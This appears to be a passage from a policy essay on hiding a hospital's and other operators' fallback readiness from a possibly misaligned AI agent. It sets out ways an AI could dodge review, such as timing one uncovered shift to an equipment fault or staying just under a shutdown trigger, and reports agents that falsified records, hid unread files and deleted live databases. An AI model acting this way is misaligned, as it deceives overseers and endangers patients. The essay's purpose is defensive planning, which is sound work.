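Asking people is another independent check, and it takes little effort. Suppose the hospital's agent credits 60 nurses with the last paper-charting drill, but 15 of them were not there. If the preparedness coordinator phones five of the 60 at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the 15 is 78%, and with ten calls it is 96%. As the Oak Ridge rosters showed, some people will vouch for training they never had, so it would be better to ask each nurse to find the box of charts and fill one in.

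Random calls are much worse at finding a small, targeted lie. If the agent falsified records only for the three nurses due to work on one night, five calls would reach at least one of them only 23% of the time. To catch that kind of lie, the coordinator would have to test the staff of individual shifts.

### A roster that breaks no rule

A roster can lower readiness even if every drill record is true. Suppose a control room has 12 operators in four shifts of three, and six of the 12 have recently practised running the plant by hand. Of the 220 ways to choose three operators from 12, 20 include nobody with recent practice, so random assignment leaves a given shift without a recently drilled operator about 9% of the time.

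In a random roster, the chance that at least one of the four shifts has no drilled operator is 36%. About one random roster in 150 has two such shifts, but a scheduler can deliberately produce one by assigning the six undrilled operators to the same two shifts. Every operator still has a valid licence, legal hours and the holidays they asked for.

A reviewer might notice a roster with two uncovered shifts, but about a third of rosters have one by chance. An AI that wanted to avoid attention would therefore leave only one and choose which shift it was. It could wait for a week when a generator is disassembled and assign three undrilled operators to that night's shift. Counting uncovered shifts over a year would reveal nothing unusual, so the reviewer would have to check whether they coincided with equipment faults.

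The timing of drills can also lower readiness, even when the organisation follows its drill rule. Suppose the rule requires one drill every two months, attended by whichever three-operator shift is on duty, and operators count as drilled for six months afterwards. If the last three drills fell on three different shifts, nine operators are drilled. If all three fell on the same shift, only three are.

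At Oak Ridge, long hours seem to have had a similar effect unintentionally. DOE's manual set 60 hours a week as the limit for safe operations, but 39% of the special response officers at Y-12 averaged more in fiscal year 2004. Managers replied that the union agreement allowed the hours. All ten guards inspectors asked about fitness said they sometimes skipped required exercise because of overtime. The force's aerobic capacity fell by 3.3% between 2000 and 2003, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General, although about 98% of guards still passed the annual fitness test. An AI told only to fill every shift could cause the same gradual decline without any hostile aim.

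A fixed rule can remove much of this freedom. If every shift must include at least one drilled operator, six drilled operators can cover four shifts with two to spare. A supervisor can check the roster in a minute by comparing its 12 names with the list of six. The list should come from the drill's sign-in sheet, which the drill leader keeps, because an agent that maintains the list could satisfy the rule by adding the name of someone who missed the drill.

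One drilled person per shift may not be enough, however. If each operator misses 5% of shifts through illness, a shift with one drilled operator will have none 5% of the time. With two, both are absent only 0.25% of the time if their absences are independent, but covering four shifts this way takes eight drilled operators. The hospital's Saturday night shift in August might also have met the one-person rule, even though five of the six intensive care nurses had joined since the February drill. The sixth could hardly have taught them all to chart on paper during an outage, so a busy ward needs a minimum share of drilled staff.

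The nursing director already approves every roster, but her approval helps little if she checks only that each shift is full. She needs to know what a bad roster looks like and to have the drill list in front of her.

### False accounts from AI agents

The Oak Ridge guards had jobs and reputations to protect. AI agents also give false accounts of their work, sometimes with no comparable motive. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit. They recorded which files each agent opened, and counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to that file. They also planted defects in the files, then compared what each agent had read with what it reported.

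| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 77% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58% |

More than half of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. If a hospital asked such an agent to read a year of generator tests, it might receive a confident summary that covered only seven months. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to divide the work among several agents, the agents more often read every file, but at least 83% of each model's incomplete reviews still hid the gap.

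The rates probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary use, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour and the researchers made the tasks more demanding. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded agents for appearing to finish, and the results do not show that the agents intended to deceive. The effect on a drill record could be much the same with or without that intention.

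In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), researchers gave 11 agents simple tasks in environments that obstructed them. Agents hid failures and claimed to have done things they had not, and several models went further, making up a file and passing it off as one they had downloaded. A made-up backup file could go unnoticed until someone tried to restore it.

Pressure to meet a target can also lead an agent to rewrite the underlying data. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent's target conflicted with the rules in its instructions. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. Without any evidence of error, Minimax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as probable data entry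 mistakes and overwrote them all with passing values.

In another scenario, which is closer to readiness, a hospital's leaders require a safety-monitoring score of at least 98 to avoid an outside audit. Some scenarios also contain weak checks, such as a script that confirms a safety log exists without verifying its contents. An inspector who ticks a box because a drill report is on file makes the same mistake.

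The 12 models broke rules at very different rates, from no violations in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5, so a supplier's routine update could make a rostering agent less trustworthy. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own violations, the models recognised about 83% of them as unethical, so ignorance of the rules explains little of the behaviour. The scenarios are a stress test scored by other AI models, and the rates don't estimate how often agents falsify records at work.

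These experiments also suggest how to catch a false report. Smyth and colleagues could tell that files were unread because they had a log of every action the agent took, and they recommend checking reports against such evidence. The logs need protection too. After AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

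### Agents and backups

A database backup is a fallback, and AI agents have already deleted backups and given people wrong information about them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing Replit's AI coding agent. During a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), it then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work. He tried it himself and recovered the data.

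The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or not known what was possible. He also accused it of trying to cover up the deletion with fabricated reports and user data, according to SFist (2025). A user who believed the agent's wrong answer would have given up on a fallback that worked.

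On 24 April 2026, another coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental companies could not find the records of people arriving to collect their cars. The founder, Jer Crane, said the backups sat on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command removed both. This was a common-cause failure. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes how Crane and his customers rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, which the agent had not touched.

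The hosting company, Railway, first indicated that it could not recover the data, as Tom's Hardware reported, but restored it within days. Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. The display was a poor guide to whether the fallback worked, even though nobody had falsified anything.

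Railway has since delayed every such deletion by 48 hours, so that a customer can undo it. A hospital could apply the same delay when its agent closes a repair ticket or cancels an order for parts, and notify the mechanic by a route that doesn't pass through the agent.

People may not learn that a backup is broken until they need it, as a disputed case from Sweden shows. In October 2026, a reality show lost its finished season weeks before broadcast, and the programme director said the backup system had failed. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The editors had to start again from the raw footage. Trying to restore a file earlier might have exposed the broken backup, whoever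 deleted the season.

### False readings from working sensors

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known precedent for false monitoring. It attacked the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist who analysed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the valves. Operators saw normal readings on their screens, and alarm software that relied on the same readings detected no fault.

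Those valves were part of a protection system that let the plant keep running when individual centrifuges failed. The malware therefore disabled a kind of fallback and hid this from the people who depended on it.

Stuxnet contained no AI, and its makers needed great skill to get it into the plant. An AI that monitors standby generators already sits between the sensors and the staff. If it also writes the inspection records, as iFactory advertises, a false reading and a false record could each make the other look correct. A mechanic can guard against this by starting the generator, running it under a real load and reading a gauge that isn't connected to the network.

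### People falsify readiness records too

People made every false record at Oak Ridge, and the guards there were not unusual. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, describes army officers who routinely reported training as complete when it was not. In an earlier study, Wong had counted 297 days of mandatory activities that company commanders had to fit into 256 available training days. Because the army demanded more than its units had time to do, many officers had come to treat false reports as a normal part of the job.

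An AI could make such records more accurate. The Oak Ridge inspectors spent about four months on fieldwork and compared the records of 21 guards from a force of several hundred. Software could compare everyone's records every night, and even a simple check would have caught an officer who received credit for 24 hours of courses in one day. A hospital that keeps AI away from its readiness records altogether would give up this benefit, and its records might be no more accurate as a result.

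But this benefit doesn't depend on letting the same AI write the roster and the drill reports. Comparing training hours with payroll takes only subtraction, which an ordinary program can do and a person can verify. A language model would be more useful for reading free text, such as spotting a drill report copied from last year with a new date. It could do that with permission to read the records but not to change them. Someone should also recheck a few of the reports it clears, because the agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests often skipped files.

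Impossible demands can lead both people and AI agents to falsify records. Wong and Gerras urged the army to restrain the growth of its requirements, and the agents that Li and colleagues tested often falsified data when they could not honestly reach a target. A hospital that wants accurate drill records should therefore make it safe for both people and agents to report that only 60% of the nurses attended.

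People who falsify records usually have colleagues who know about it. An allegation prompted the 2005 inspection, and guards and supervisors told the inspectors what had happened in tests over nearly 20 years. If a single AI wrote all the records, there might be no colleague who could report that they were false.

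## Which readiness information to withhold and which to show

A hospital that hides readiness information from its AI may also make false records harder to catch, because fewer people will know what the records should contain and be able to report errors. It may also lose useful warnings. On that Saturday night in August, only the agent could have told the duty manager how the three weaknesses combined. A simple program that counts open weaknesses every evening could provide the same warning, but there are stronger arguments for openness.

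### Readiness as a deterrent

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that preparing for an AI to escape human control could discourage an AI from trying to escape. An AI planning a takeover has to predict how people will respond. If every large power station has a physical shutdown that no software can override, and food and medicine would still reach people during a blackout, the AI can be less sure that its plan would work.

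The threat of a shutdown must also be credible. Leaders may refuse to cut off power or networks if doing so would cause a catastrophe, and an AI could rely on their refusal. Similarly, hospital managers who cannot run their wards without an AI can make only a weak threat to switch it off. Better preparation reduces the harm a shutdown would do, which makes the threat more credible.

Gruetzemacher is writing about national or global disasters, and offers an argument rather than experimental evidence. The deterrent works only on an AI that deliberately opposes people, so it doesn't prevent unintended failures. The AI has to believe that people could cope without it. That depends on their general ability to cope, so nobody has to reveal the state of the fallback on a given night. A live display of which generators were working would weaken the deterrent, which relies partly on the AI's uncertainty.

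Under the deterrence condition in *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), an attacker strikes only if the value of success, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds what it would give up by attacking. Suppose success is worth ten times what the AI would give up, such as its continued use by the hospital. The AI then attacks only if its chance of success is above 10%. As in the earlier example, an attack works 50% of the time against a weak fallback and 5% of the time against a ready one, and the fallback is down 2% of the time.

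In this example, showing only this average prevents an attack, because an AI that knows it expects to succeed with probability 0.059 and leaves the hospital alone. If the hospital kept everything secret, the AI might guess that the fallback was down 30% of the time. It would then expect to succeed with probability 0.185 and attack. The attack would probably fail, but the hospital would still have to deal with it. An AI that could see the fallback's state would do nothing on ready nights and attack on the first weak one, when its chance of success is 0.5.

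### When a defender should announce its defences

Bier's condition comes from a model in *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007). A defender divides its resources among several sites, and an attacker then picks one to attack. The defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each site, but can assign probabilities to the possible values. Under these assumptions, the defender does at least as well by announcing its defences as by hiding them, because it could always announce the plan it would have used in secret. It may also find a better plan, such as guarding the most valuable site so visibly that the attacker chooses a site where success would do less damage.

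Bier names several situations in which this result may fail. A defender that has guarded the wrong sites may prefer to hide the mistake. An attacker that doesn't know which sites are valuable may infer this from where the guards are. Some hackers prefer well-defended systems because they enjoy the challenge.

The exception most relevant to fallbacks is a defence that cannot be divided. An airline with too few air marshals for every flight does better to keep secret which flights have one. If it could spread the same protection evenly across all flights, it might do well to announce it. For the same reason, a hospital should hide which weekends its reserve team will cover, though it can announce the odds that any given weekend is covered.

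Secrecy can also help a defender with private information about itself. Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, modelled a defender who can tell the truth about its defences, lie or say nothing. The defender should tell the truth if the attacker already knows what kind of defender it faces and honesty costs no more than the alternatives. But secrecy or lying may work better when the defender's costs or weaknesses are private, because a weak defender can then pass for a strong one.

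*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extends the model to several periods. Secrecy or lying can help the defender for at most one period if the attacker learns at the start of each period what the defender really did in the last one, but it can help for longer if the true defence stays hidden.

Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied a defender who can add protection to a weak site only by showing the attacker that the site is weak. If weak sites are at least as hard to improve as strong ones, the defender usually does best to treat all sites alike, but if they are easier to improve, the extra protection may be worth the information it reveals. A hospital with a broken generator is often in the second position, because a rented generator does far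 more good that week than in an ordinary week. The hospital should then rent one even if the AI can work out why from the delivery.

These models also depend on knowing what the attacker wants, which is especially hard when the attacker is a misaligned AI. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, found that announcing defences helps considerably only when attacker and defender value the targets similarly. A defender who misjudges the attacker may spend too much on some targets and leave others undefended. For example, a hospital might guard its operating theatres most closely, while an AI that wanted to stay in service cared more about the spare server that could replace it. Secrecy is more robust to such mistakes because it leads the defender to protect every target.

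This is consistent with Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, who assume that the defender is uncertain but assigns the correct probabilities. A hospital cannot be confident that its probabilities are correct, so it should not rely on announcements to steer an AI from one target to another. Announcing that the whole fallback is strong requires less knowledge of what the AI wants.

### What secrecy costs the public

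In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) asked when a government should share information that terrorists could use. One of their examples is the American power grid, where many important substations use custom-built transformers that can take months to replace. Power companies traditionally kept no spares because the transformers rarely failed in normal use. The industry became serious about stockpiling spares only after many articles had described the weakness.

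Shapiro and Siegel explain why owners may need this pressure. After an attack on a chemical plant, the company pays for its own repairs but probably not for all the harm to its neighbours, so it spends less on protection than society would want. Regulation doesn't always close the gap. After 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its description of the attackers that guards at nuclear plants must be able to defeat. The new description left out some weapons identified as threats in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought defending against them would be too expensive. Public reports by congressional auditors helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

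One compromise is to tell only the officials who need to know, which requires first working out who they are. Alaska's main telephone exchange is in Seattle, and Seattle officials did not understand its importance until outside analysts pointed it out. A local official told Shapiro and Siegel that secrecy hindered emergency planning and that the lack of detail would not have discouraged a terrorist. Selective sharing is more practical when the weakness and its owner are already known, as in a hospital with one regulator, though the regulator must still be willing to insist on a repair.

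The transformer shortage lasted for years, so public pressure had time to work. A fuel pump that fails on Thursday and is replaced on Tuesday gives a journalist or an inspector nothing to act on. The public needs facts that stay true for months, such as how many tests the hospital missed, how many nurses attended drills and how long repairs usually took. An attacker who is watching gains mostly from facts that last for hours or days.

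### Publish the average and hide tonight's state

The best arguments for openness and for secrecy therefore apply largely to different information. A hospital can deter an AI and answer to the public by publishing its policy and average test results, while keeping the current state of its fallbacks secret. For example, it might publish that it has two generators, tests them every month and passed 58 of its last 60 tests, without revealing whether the generators work tonight.

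The average has to come from enough tests to be reliable. A fallback that fails 22% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing 12 monthly tests in a row, so a perfect year is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. In the deterrence example, the AI attacks if it thinks the fallback is down more than about 11% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate that high by the same 5% standard would take 26 passes in a row. A hospital that runs few tests could combine several years of results.

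The average can also reveal the state if the hospital updates it too often. A change from 58 passes in 60 tests to 58 in 61 would show that the latest test had failed. The hospital can avoid this by publishing the average once a year on a fixed date. Publishing separate averages for each day of the week would also be a mistake, since they might show that Sunday nights were always the worst.

Turning the agent off would be more convincing than any published figure. If the hospital ran on its fallback for one unannounced afternoon every three months, it would learn whether managers were able and willing to do without the agent, and the agent could see the result in later records.

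### A fallback that is weak on average

Showing an AI accurate readiness figures may lead it to attack if the fallback is unreliable. In the example, if the AI knew the fallback was down 20% of the time, it would estimate its probability of success at 0.14 and attack. If it had wrongly guessed 5%, it would have estimated 0.07 and not attacked.

When some hospitals publish how ready their fallbacks are, they can expose a hospital whose fallback is weak. Suppose four hospitals have fallbacks that are down 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, and an AI knows only that the average is 9.25%. It expects to succeed with probability 0.092 at any of them and attacks none. If the best hospital publishes its figure, the AI can work out that the average for the other three is 11.7%. Its expected probability of success against them rises to 0.103, just enough to make an attack worthwhile. The hospitals at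 5% and 10% can protect themselves by publishing their own figures, but that leaves the weakest exposed. Bier describes a similar problem, in which one defender's precautions push attackers towards its neighbours.

But secrecy gives the weakest hospital little protection from its own AI, because an agent that files the drill reports knows the average even if the hospital doesn't publish it. Withholding the figure would mainly hide the problem from patients and the regulator, who could press for a repair. The hospital should have a person tell the regulator at once, and it should publish the figure after a fixed period whether or not it has improved. Security researchers often follow a similar rule, giving a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly.

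### An AI that nothing deters

Gruetzemacher warns that a system that knows it will soon be replaced may take significant risks. A system that would lose almost nothing by attacking may do so even if its chance of success is only 5%.

Publishing the fallback's average readiness would neither stop such an AI nor help it choose a night to attack. Hiding the fallback's current state would still protect the hospital, because an attacker that could watch the fallback for 90 days was about seven times as likely to succeed as one that could not.

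A hospital may be able to give the AI more to lose. Bier notes that an attacker can lose rewards for staying peaceful as well as face punishment for attacking. The outside escalation channel that sharply reduced blackmail in the experiment on ten models may have worked partly this way, by offering the models a better option. The hospital could also remove an agent's access before anyone discusses replacing it in emails it can read.

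### A drill rate that staff fail to meet

Suppose a hospital publishes a rule that its generator is tested monthly, but its mechanic has time for only one test every three months. If hidden faults arrive at a rate of 0.02 a month, the generator is unavailable about 2.9% of the time, rather than the roughly 1% expected under the published rule. Just before a test, the chance of a hidden fault is 5.8%, compared with 2% if the tests were monthly.

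An AI agent that books the mechanic's time knows about the missed tests. Zhuang and colleagues found that a false signal stops working once the attacker sees what the defender really did, and here the AI sees it almost at once. The published rule therefore misleads the regulator and the public without deterring the AI. The hospital should publish the number of tests it completed alongside the number it promised, so that a regulator who sees four tests instead of 12 can ask why. It should take the count from the generator's hour meter, not from the agent's report.

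Lying to the AI would have similar problems. If the hospital told its agent that a broken pump was working, the agent would not order a new one, and its reports would mislead the staff who relied on them. An agent that discovered the lie would have less reason to believe the hospital's true statements about its strength.

### How armed forces treat their readiness ratings

Armed forces have long had to decide who may know how ready they are. The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010), since replaced by a later edition, required unit commanders to report levels for personnel, equipment on hand, equipment condition, and training. These levels fed into an overall rating, which the commander could raise or lower using their own judgement. The regulation also set minimum security classifications for readiness reports, including the figures calculated by formula.

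Anyone can read in the regulation how the Army measured readiness and which units had to report, but a particular unit's recent rating is not public. The Army also had separate policies for auditors, Congress and the general public, so it could hide a rating from an enemy without hiding it from the people who oversee the Army.

An official who classifies information has to be able to describe the damage its release would do. According to the U.S. Army's *Classification Levels*, unauthorised disclosure could be expected to cause damage to national security if the information is Confidential, "serious damage" if it is Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" if it is Top Secret. A hospital could likewise require a written reason for every item it withholds. This would help prevent labels from spreading without good cause. By 2010, according to Shapiro and Siegel, American agencies had more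 than a hundred categories of information that was "sensitive but unclassified".

Harmless items can become secret when someone puts them together. The U.S. Army's rulebook on protecting information, *AR 380–5* (2022), calls this compilation. Under the presidential order on classification, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that deserves protection and isn't revealed by any single item. The pump ticket, the roster and the radio report from the August Saturday fit this description.

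Combining figures does not always make them safer to show. The 2010 rules gave specific instructions for readiness data about the entire Army and other large groups. An enemy planning a war may care more about the condition of the whole Army that year than about one battalion's broken trucks. A hospital's yearly average is less sensitive because it covers too long a period to help an AI choose a night to act. But a regional average might matter to an AI that worked in every hospital in the region.

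Withholding readiness figures has caused disputes. In 2017, the American command in Afghanistan classified or restricted information about the Afghan forces, including casualties, attrition and equipment readiness, that John Sopko, the US inspector general for reconstruction there, had been publishing. He objected that the Taliban already knew how the war was going, and that the people left uninformed were the taxpayers paying for it. The Afghan forces collapsed in 2021. Secrecy had made it harder for outsiders to judge how weak they were, though publishing the figures might not have saved them.

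In 2018, Congress required inspectors to examine Navy ships with minimal notice to their crews and to report each year on the fleet's condition in a form the public could read. This compromise is close to publishing average readiness, as measured by tests, while hiding the date of the next test.

### Five questions for each item

A hospital can sort its readiness information by asking five questions about each item:

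1. Is it state or policy? Policy is usually safe to show, while state can tell an AI when to act.
2. How long does it stay true? The hospital can often release a short-lived fact once it is out of date. A weakness that lasts for months needs a repair and a regulator who knows about it.
3. Does the AI need it for its job? If so, the hospital has to protect itself in some other way, or give that part of the job to someone else.
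4. Can the AI infer it anyway? If so, hiding the record helps only if the hospital also deals with the indicators.
5. Does showing it deter? A fact that makes an attack look less likely to succeed is worth showing, unless it also helps the AI avoid detection.

The hospital should withhold the open fault on the second generator from its agent. That information describes a current condition, will be out of date within days, and deters nobody. The agent sees it now because it manages the maintenance tickets, but a mechanic or an ordinary program could do that work. The agent might still infer the fault from overtime and badge records, so the hospital should deal with those too. The hospital can publish the number of faults and the average repair time at the end of the year.

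The table applies the questions to 11 items for a case where the agent builds the roster, plans routine drills and sends messages to staff, but no longer handles maintenance, fuel or unannounced drills.

| Item | State or policy | Stays true for | AI needs it | AI can infer it | Deters | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the fallback | Policy | Years | No | Easily | Yes | Show |
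| Required number of drills | Policy | Years | Yes | Easily | Yes, if staff comply | Show |
| Average drill results | Past state | About a year | No | Partly | Yes, if good | Show in aggregate, once a year |
| One ward's failed drill | State | Until the ward improves | No | Partly | No | Show late, after a retest or a fixed deadline |
| Open generator faults | State | Days | No | Partly | No | Keep out; show yearly totals |
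| Date of the next unannounced drill | State | Until the drill | No | Partly | No | Keep out; show afterwards |
| Fuel level | State | Days or weeks | No | Partly | Only as a guaranteed minimum | Keep out; show the minimum |
| Activation codes | State | Until changed | No | No, if random | No | Keep out |
| Triggers for switching to manual | Policy | Years | Some | Partly | Yes, in outline | Must see some; keep the rest out |
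| Tonight's qualified staff | State | Hours | Yes | Yes | No | Must see availability; keep drill records out |
| Emergency contacts | State | Months | Yes | Yes | No | Must see; keep a separate copy |

Instead of showing the current fuel level, a hospital can promise to keep enough diesel for 72 hours and have the supplier top up the tank on a fixed schedule. The agent then knows that the hospital could run its generators for three days, which may deter it, but it cannot tell from the orders when the tank is lowest. If the tank often falls below the minimum, the promise has the same problem as the missed monthly tests.

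The easiest decision is to withhold activation codes, the passwords or keys that staff use to start the fallback or lock the AI out. Showing them would deter nobody, and an AI that had them might be able to block the switch to manual operation. A code that has passed through the AI's email is no longer secret, so staff should change it.

### What protects the items the AI must see

To build a roster, the agent needs to know who is available tonight and each nurse's hours, licence and clinical skills. It can do without the list of who has practised paper charting, which a supervisor can keep and check the roster against.

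An agent can infer part of the withheld list from the checks on its rosters. In the control-room example, six of the 12 operators had drilled recently, and every shift of three needed at least one of them. If the supervisor sends a shift back for breaking this rule, the agent learns that all three operators on it are undrilled, which is half of the undrilled group. The supervisor should therefore swap names without giving a reason, and sometimes swap names on shifts that already meet the rule. An agent that compared many rosters might still infer some of the list, but more slowly.

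Making the agent's knowledge less useful helps more. If every shift has enough drilled staff, no night is much weaker than another. The hospital can also put one drilled nurse on call each night, chosen at random from a list the agent cannot see, and pay everyone on the list the same amount each month so that the agent cannot tell from the payroll who was chosen. If 5% of shifts have no drilled nurse and the on-call nurse misses one call in ten, the ward is left without a drilled nurse on only 0.5% of shifts.

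Triggers for switching to manual are an exception to the rule that policy is safe to show. An agent that must hand over control when its data feed fails has to know that trigger. But if it knew that managers would switch it off after three unexplained errors in a week, it could stop at two. The hospital should keep triggers based on suspicion on paper, known to a few people, and tell everyone else only that managers may switch the agent off at any time without giving a reason. This may deter the agent without revealing how much it can get away with.

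The main danger with emergency contacts is that the agent might change a number or fail to deliver a message. Letting it know the mechanic's phone number does little harm. Each ward can keep a printed call list that a person updates, and someone can ring a few of the numbers every month. Staff who receive a message cancelling a switch to manual should phone the sender on the printed number before obeying it.

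The answers to the five questions change whenever the agent's job does. If the hospital later asks it to order diesel, the agent will need to know something about the fuel level. Managers should therefore answer the questions again before assigning the new task, while they can still decide to leave the ordering to a person.

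## Whether the separation can be kept up in practice

A hospital that has a person order its fuel also has to keep the fuel figures where its agent cannot read them. A restricted folder is the easiest option, but it fails if the agent has or can get administrator rights. Stronger barriers range from keeping the figures on paper to putting them on a separate network, and each makes some ordinary job harder.

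### Disconnecting the vital systems

The most detailed official advice on separation comes from CI Fortify, an international initiative that CISA joined in May 2026 with guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA told operators to assume that in a conflict their internet, telecoms and suppliers would be unreliable and attackers would already have some access to their operational technology. CISA said operators should be able to run vital systems cut off from everything else "for weeks to months", and should also practise manual operation in case the isolation fails.

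In July, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners published a guide to this kind of separation. An operator lists the systems it cannot do without, maps every connection to them, and builds points where staff can physically disconnect them. Two networks can look separate and still depend on the same login service, clock or backup system, so the operator also has to find and remove these shared dependencies. If the hospital moved its generator records to a new server but kept the old login service, an agent that could reset passwords could still reach the records.

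The agencies say that generators and other standby power should not be controllable from non-critical networks. This rule would stop an AI in the business offices from switching off the backup supply, as the intruders in Ukraine did in 2015, but not from reading the generator's condition if the readings still reach the offices. It also prevents a supplier from adjusting the generator remotely, so the hospital has to wait for a mechanic.

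Operators should periodically test the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss a dependency. The test interrupts the automatic exchange of data, so staff have to do by hand whatever relied on it. The test date is also worth hiding from an embedded AI, for the same reasons as the date of a drill.

The agencies illustrate gradual isolation with a fictional electricity transmission company. The company first stops remote workers from reaching its OT, then stops remote access from its own offices, and only then cuts the links between OT and other networks. Each step leaves an outside attacker fewer ways in. But an embedded AI could take the early steps as a warning while it was still connected to the OT. Operators who suspect the AI itself should therefore cut its links first.

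The guide lists several drawbacks of isolation. Isolated systems miss software patches, and operators see less of what happens outside them. Staff have to carry files across on memory sticks, which can bring in malware, and the machines that scan the sticks may miss their own updates. For operators that depend on internet-facing services or on many scattered sites, complete physical isolation "may not be operationally feasible". The agencies advise these operators to strengthen the boundary, encrypt anything sent over other companies' lines, and prepare to rebuild their systems quickly.

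Even so, CISA (2026) says in its notice of the guide that physical isolation "remains the most risk-effective solution". Software settings can also divide a network by keeping one group of machines from reaching another, but CISA and ASD's ACSC call such controls "minimally effective". According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute announced in December 2026 that the strongest models had compromised its hardest simulated network. This favours physical barriers, because a capable AI may get round a software setting but cannot plug in a cable.

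Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC still urged organisations to make sure they could isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services running.

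CI Fortify is about hostile states and criminals, but most of its advice would also work against a misaligned AI on the business network. The advice would help much less against an AI that runs inside the isolated network, because disconnecting that network leaves the AI connected to the systems it could harm. Operators therefore have to decide where the AI runs before deciding where to put the break points.

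### Links that carry data one way

A data diode passes data in only one direction, for instance through an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest considering one wherever data must move between critical and non-critical networks. If the diode points from the plant to the offices, plant readings can reach the offices but commands cannot come back. An AI in the offices then cannot close a valve, but it can still monitor the plant continuously, which may include the condition of the standby pumps.

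To hide readiness from the agent, the hospital could keep the list of drilled nurses, the open generator faults and the drill dates on a small separate computer, with the diode set to let data in but not out. Each evening the computer would receive the roster from the agent's system, compare it with the list, and show any shift with too few drilled nurses on a screen in the supervisor's office. The agent would learn something about readiness only if the supervisor then changed the roster.

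An incoming file could carry malicious code, so the computer should accept only plain lists of names and times. Much ordinary software expects a reply to each message it sends. The agencies warn that a badly deployed diode can harm operations by dropping these replies, and they tell operators to get expert advice before installing one. A large utility can probably afford this advice more easily than a hospital can.

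### Paper

CISA and ASD's ACSC also want operators to keep a secure printed copy of their isolation plan. Paper works when the network is down, and no AI can change it remotely. But it keeps the plan secret only if no AI processed the text before someone printed it. If the preparedness coordinator wrote the plan in a word processor with a built-in assistant, it has already passed through an AI-mediated channel. She could write the sensitive pages by hand or on a computer with no network connection.

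Paper also goes out of date. If 2% of the entries on a call list change each month, about 11% are wrong after six months, which is four or five names on a list of 40. Reprinting the list every three months would keep the errors below 6%. People also photograph notices with their phones, and many phones upload photographs to services that can read text in them, so the hospital should assume that its agent can learn anything posted on a ward noticeboard. Paper is therefore best for secrets that few people need, such as activation codes and the dates of unannounced drills.

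### Independent safety systems

Refineries and chemical plants have long kept one kind of fallback, the safety instrumented system, apart from the computers that run the process. It has its own sensors, controller and valves, and it shuts the process down if, for example, the pressure passes a set limit. The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, calls for enough separation that a fault in the ordinary controls doesn't disable the safety system. An AI that ran the process badly or maliciously would still be subject to the same limit.

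This protection mostly doesn't depend on secrecy. An AI gains little from knowing the exact pressure at which the valve opens. The exception is knowledge of bypasses, which engineers use to switch off part of the safety system while they test or repair it. The list of current bypasses is the most sensitive kind of readiness information, so an operator should keep it from any AI that can influence the process.

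Separation can also lapse through a small oversight. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached its safety controllers and installed malware that became known as Triton. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. Turning the key would probably have stopped the intruders. Their attack came to light when the safety system shut the plant down.

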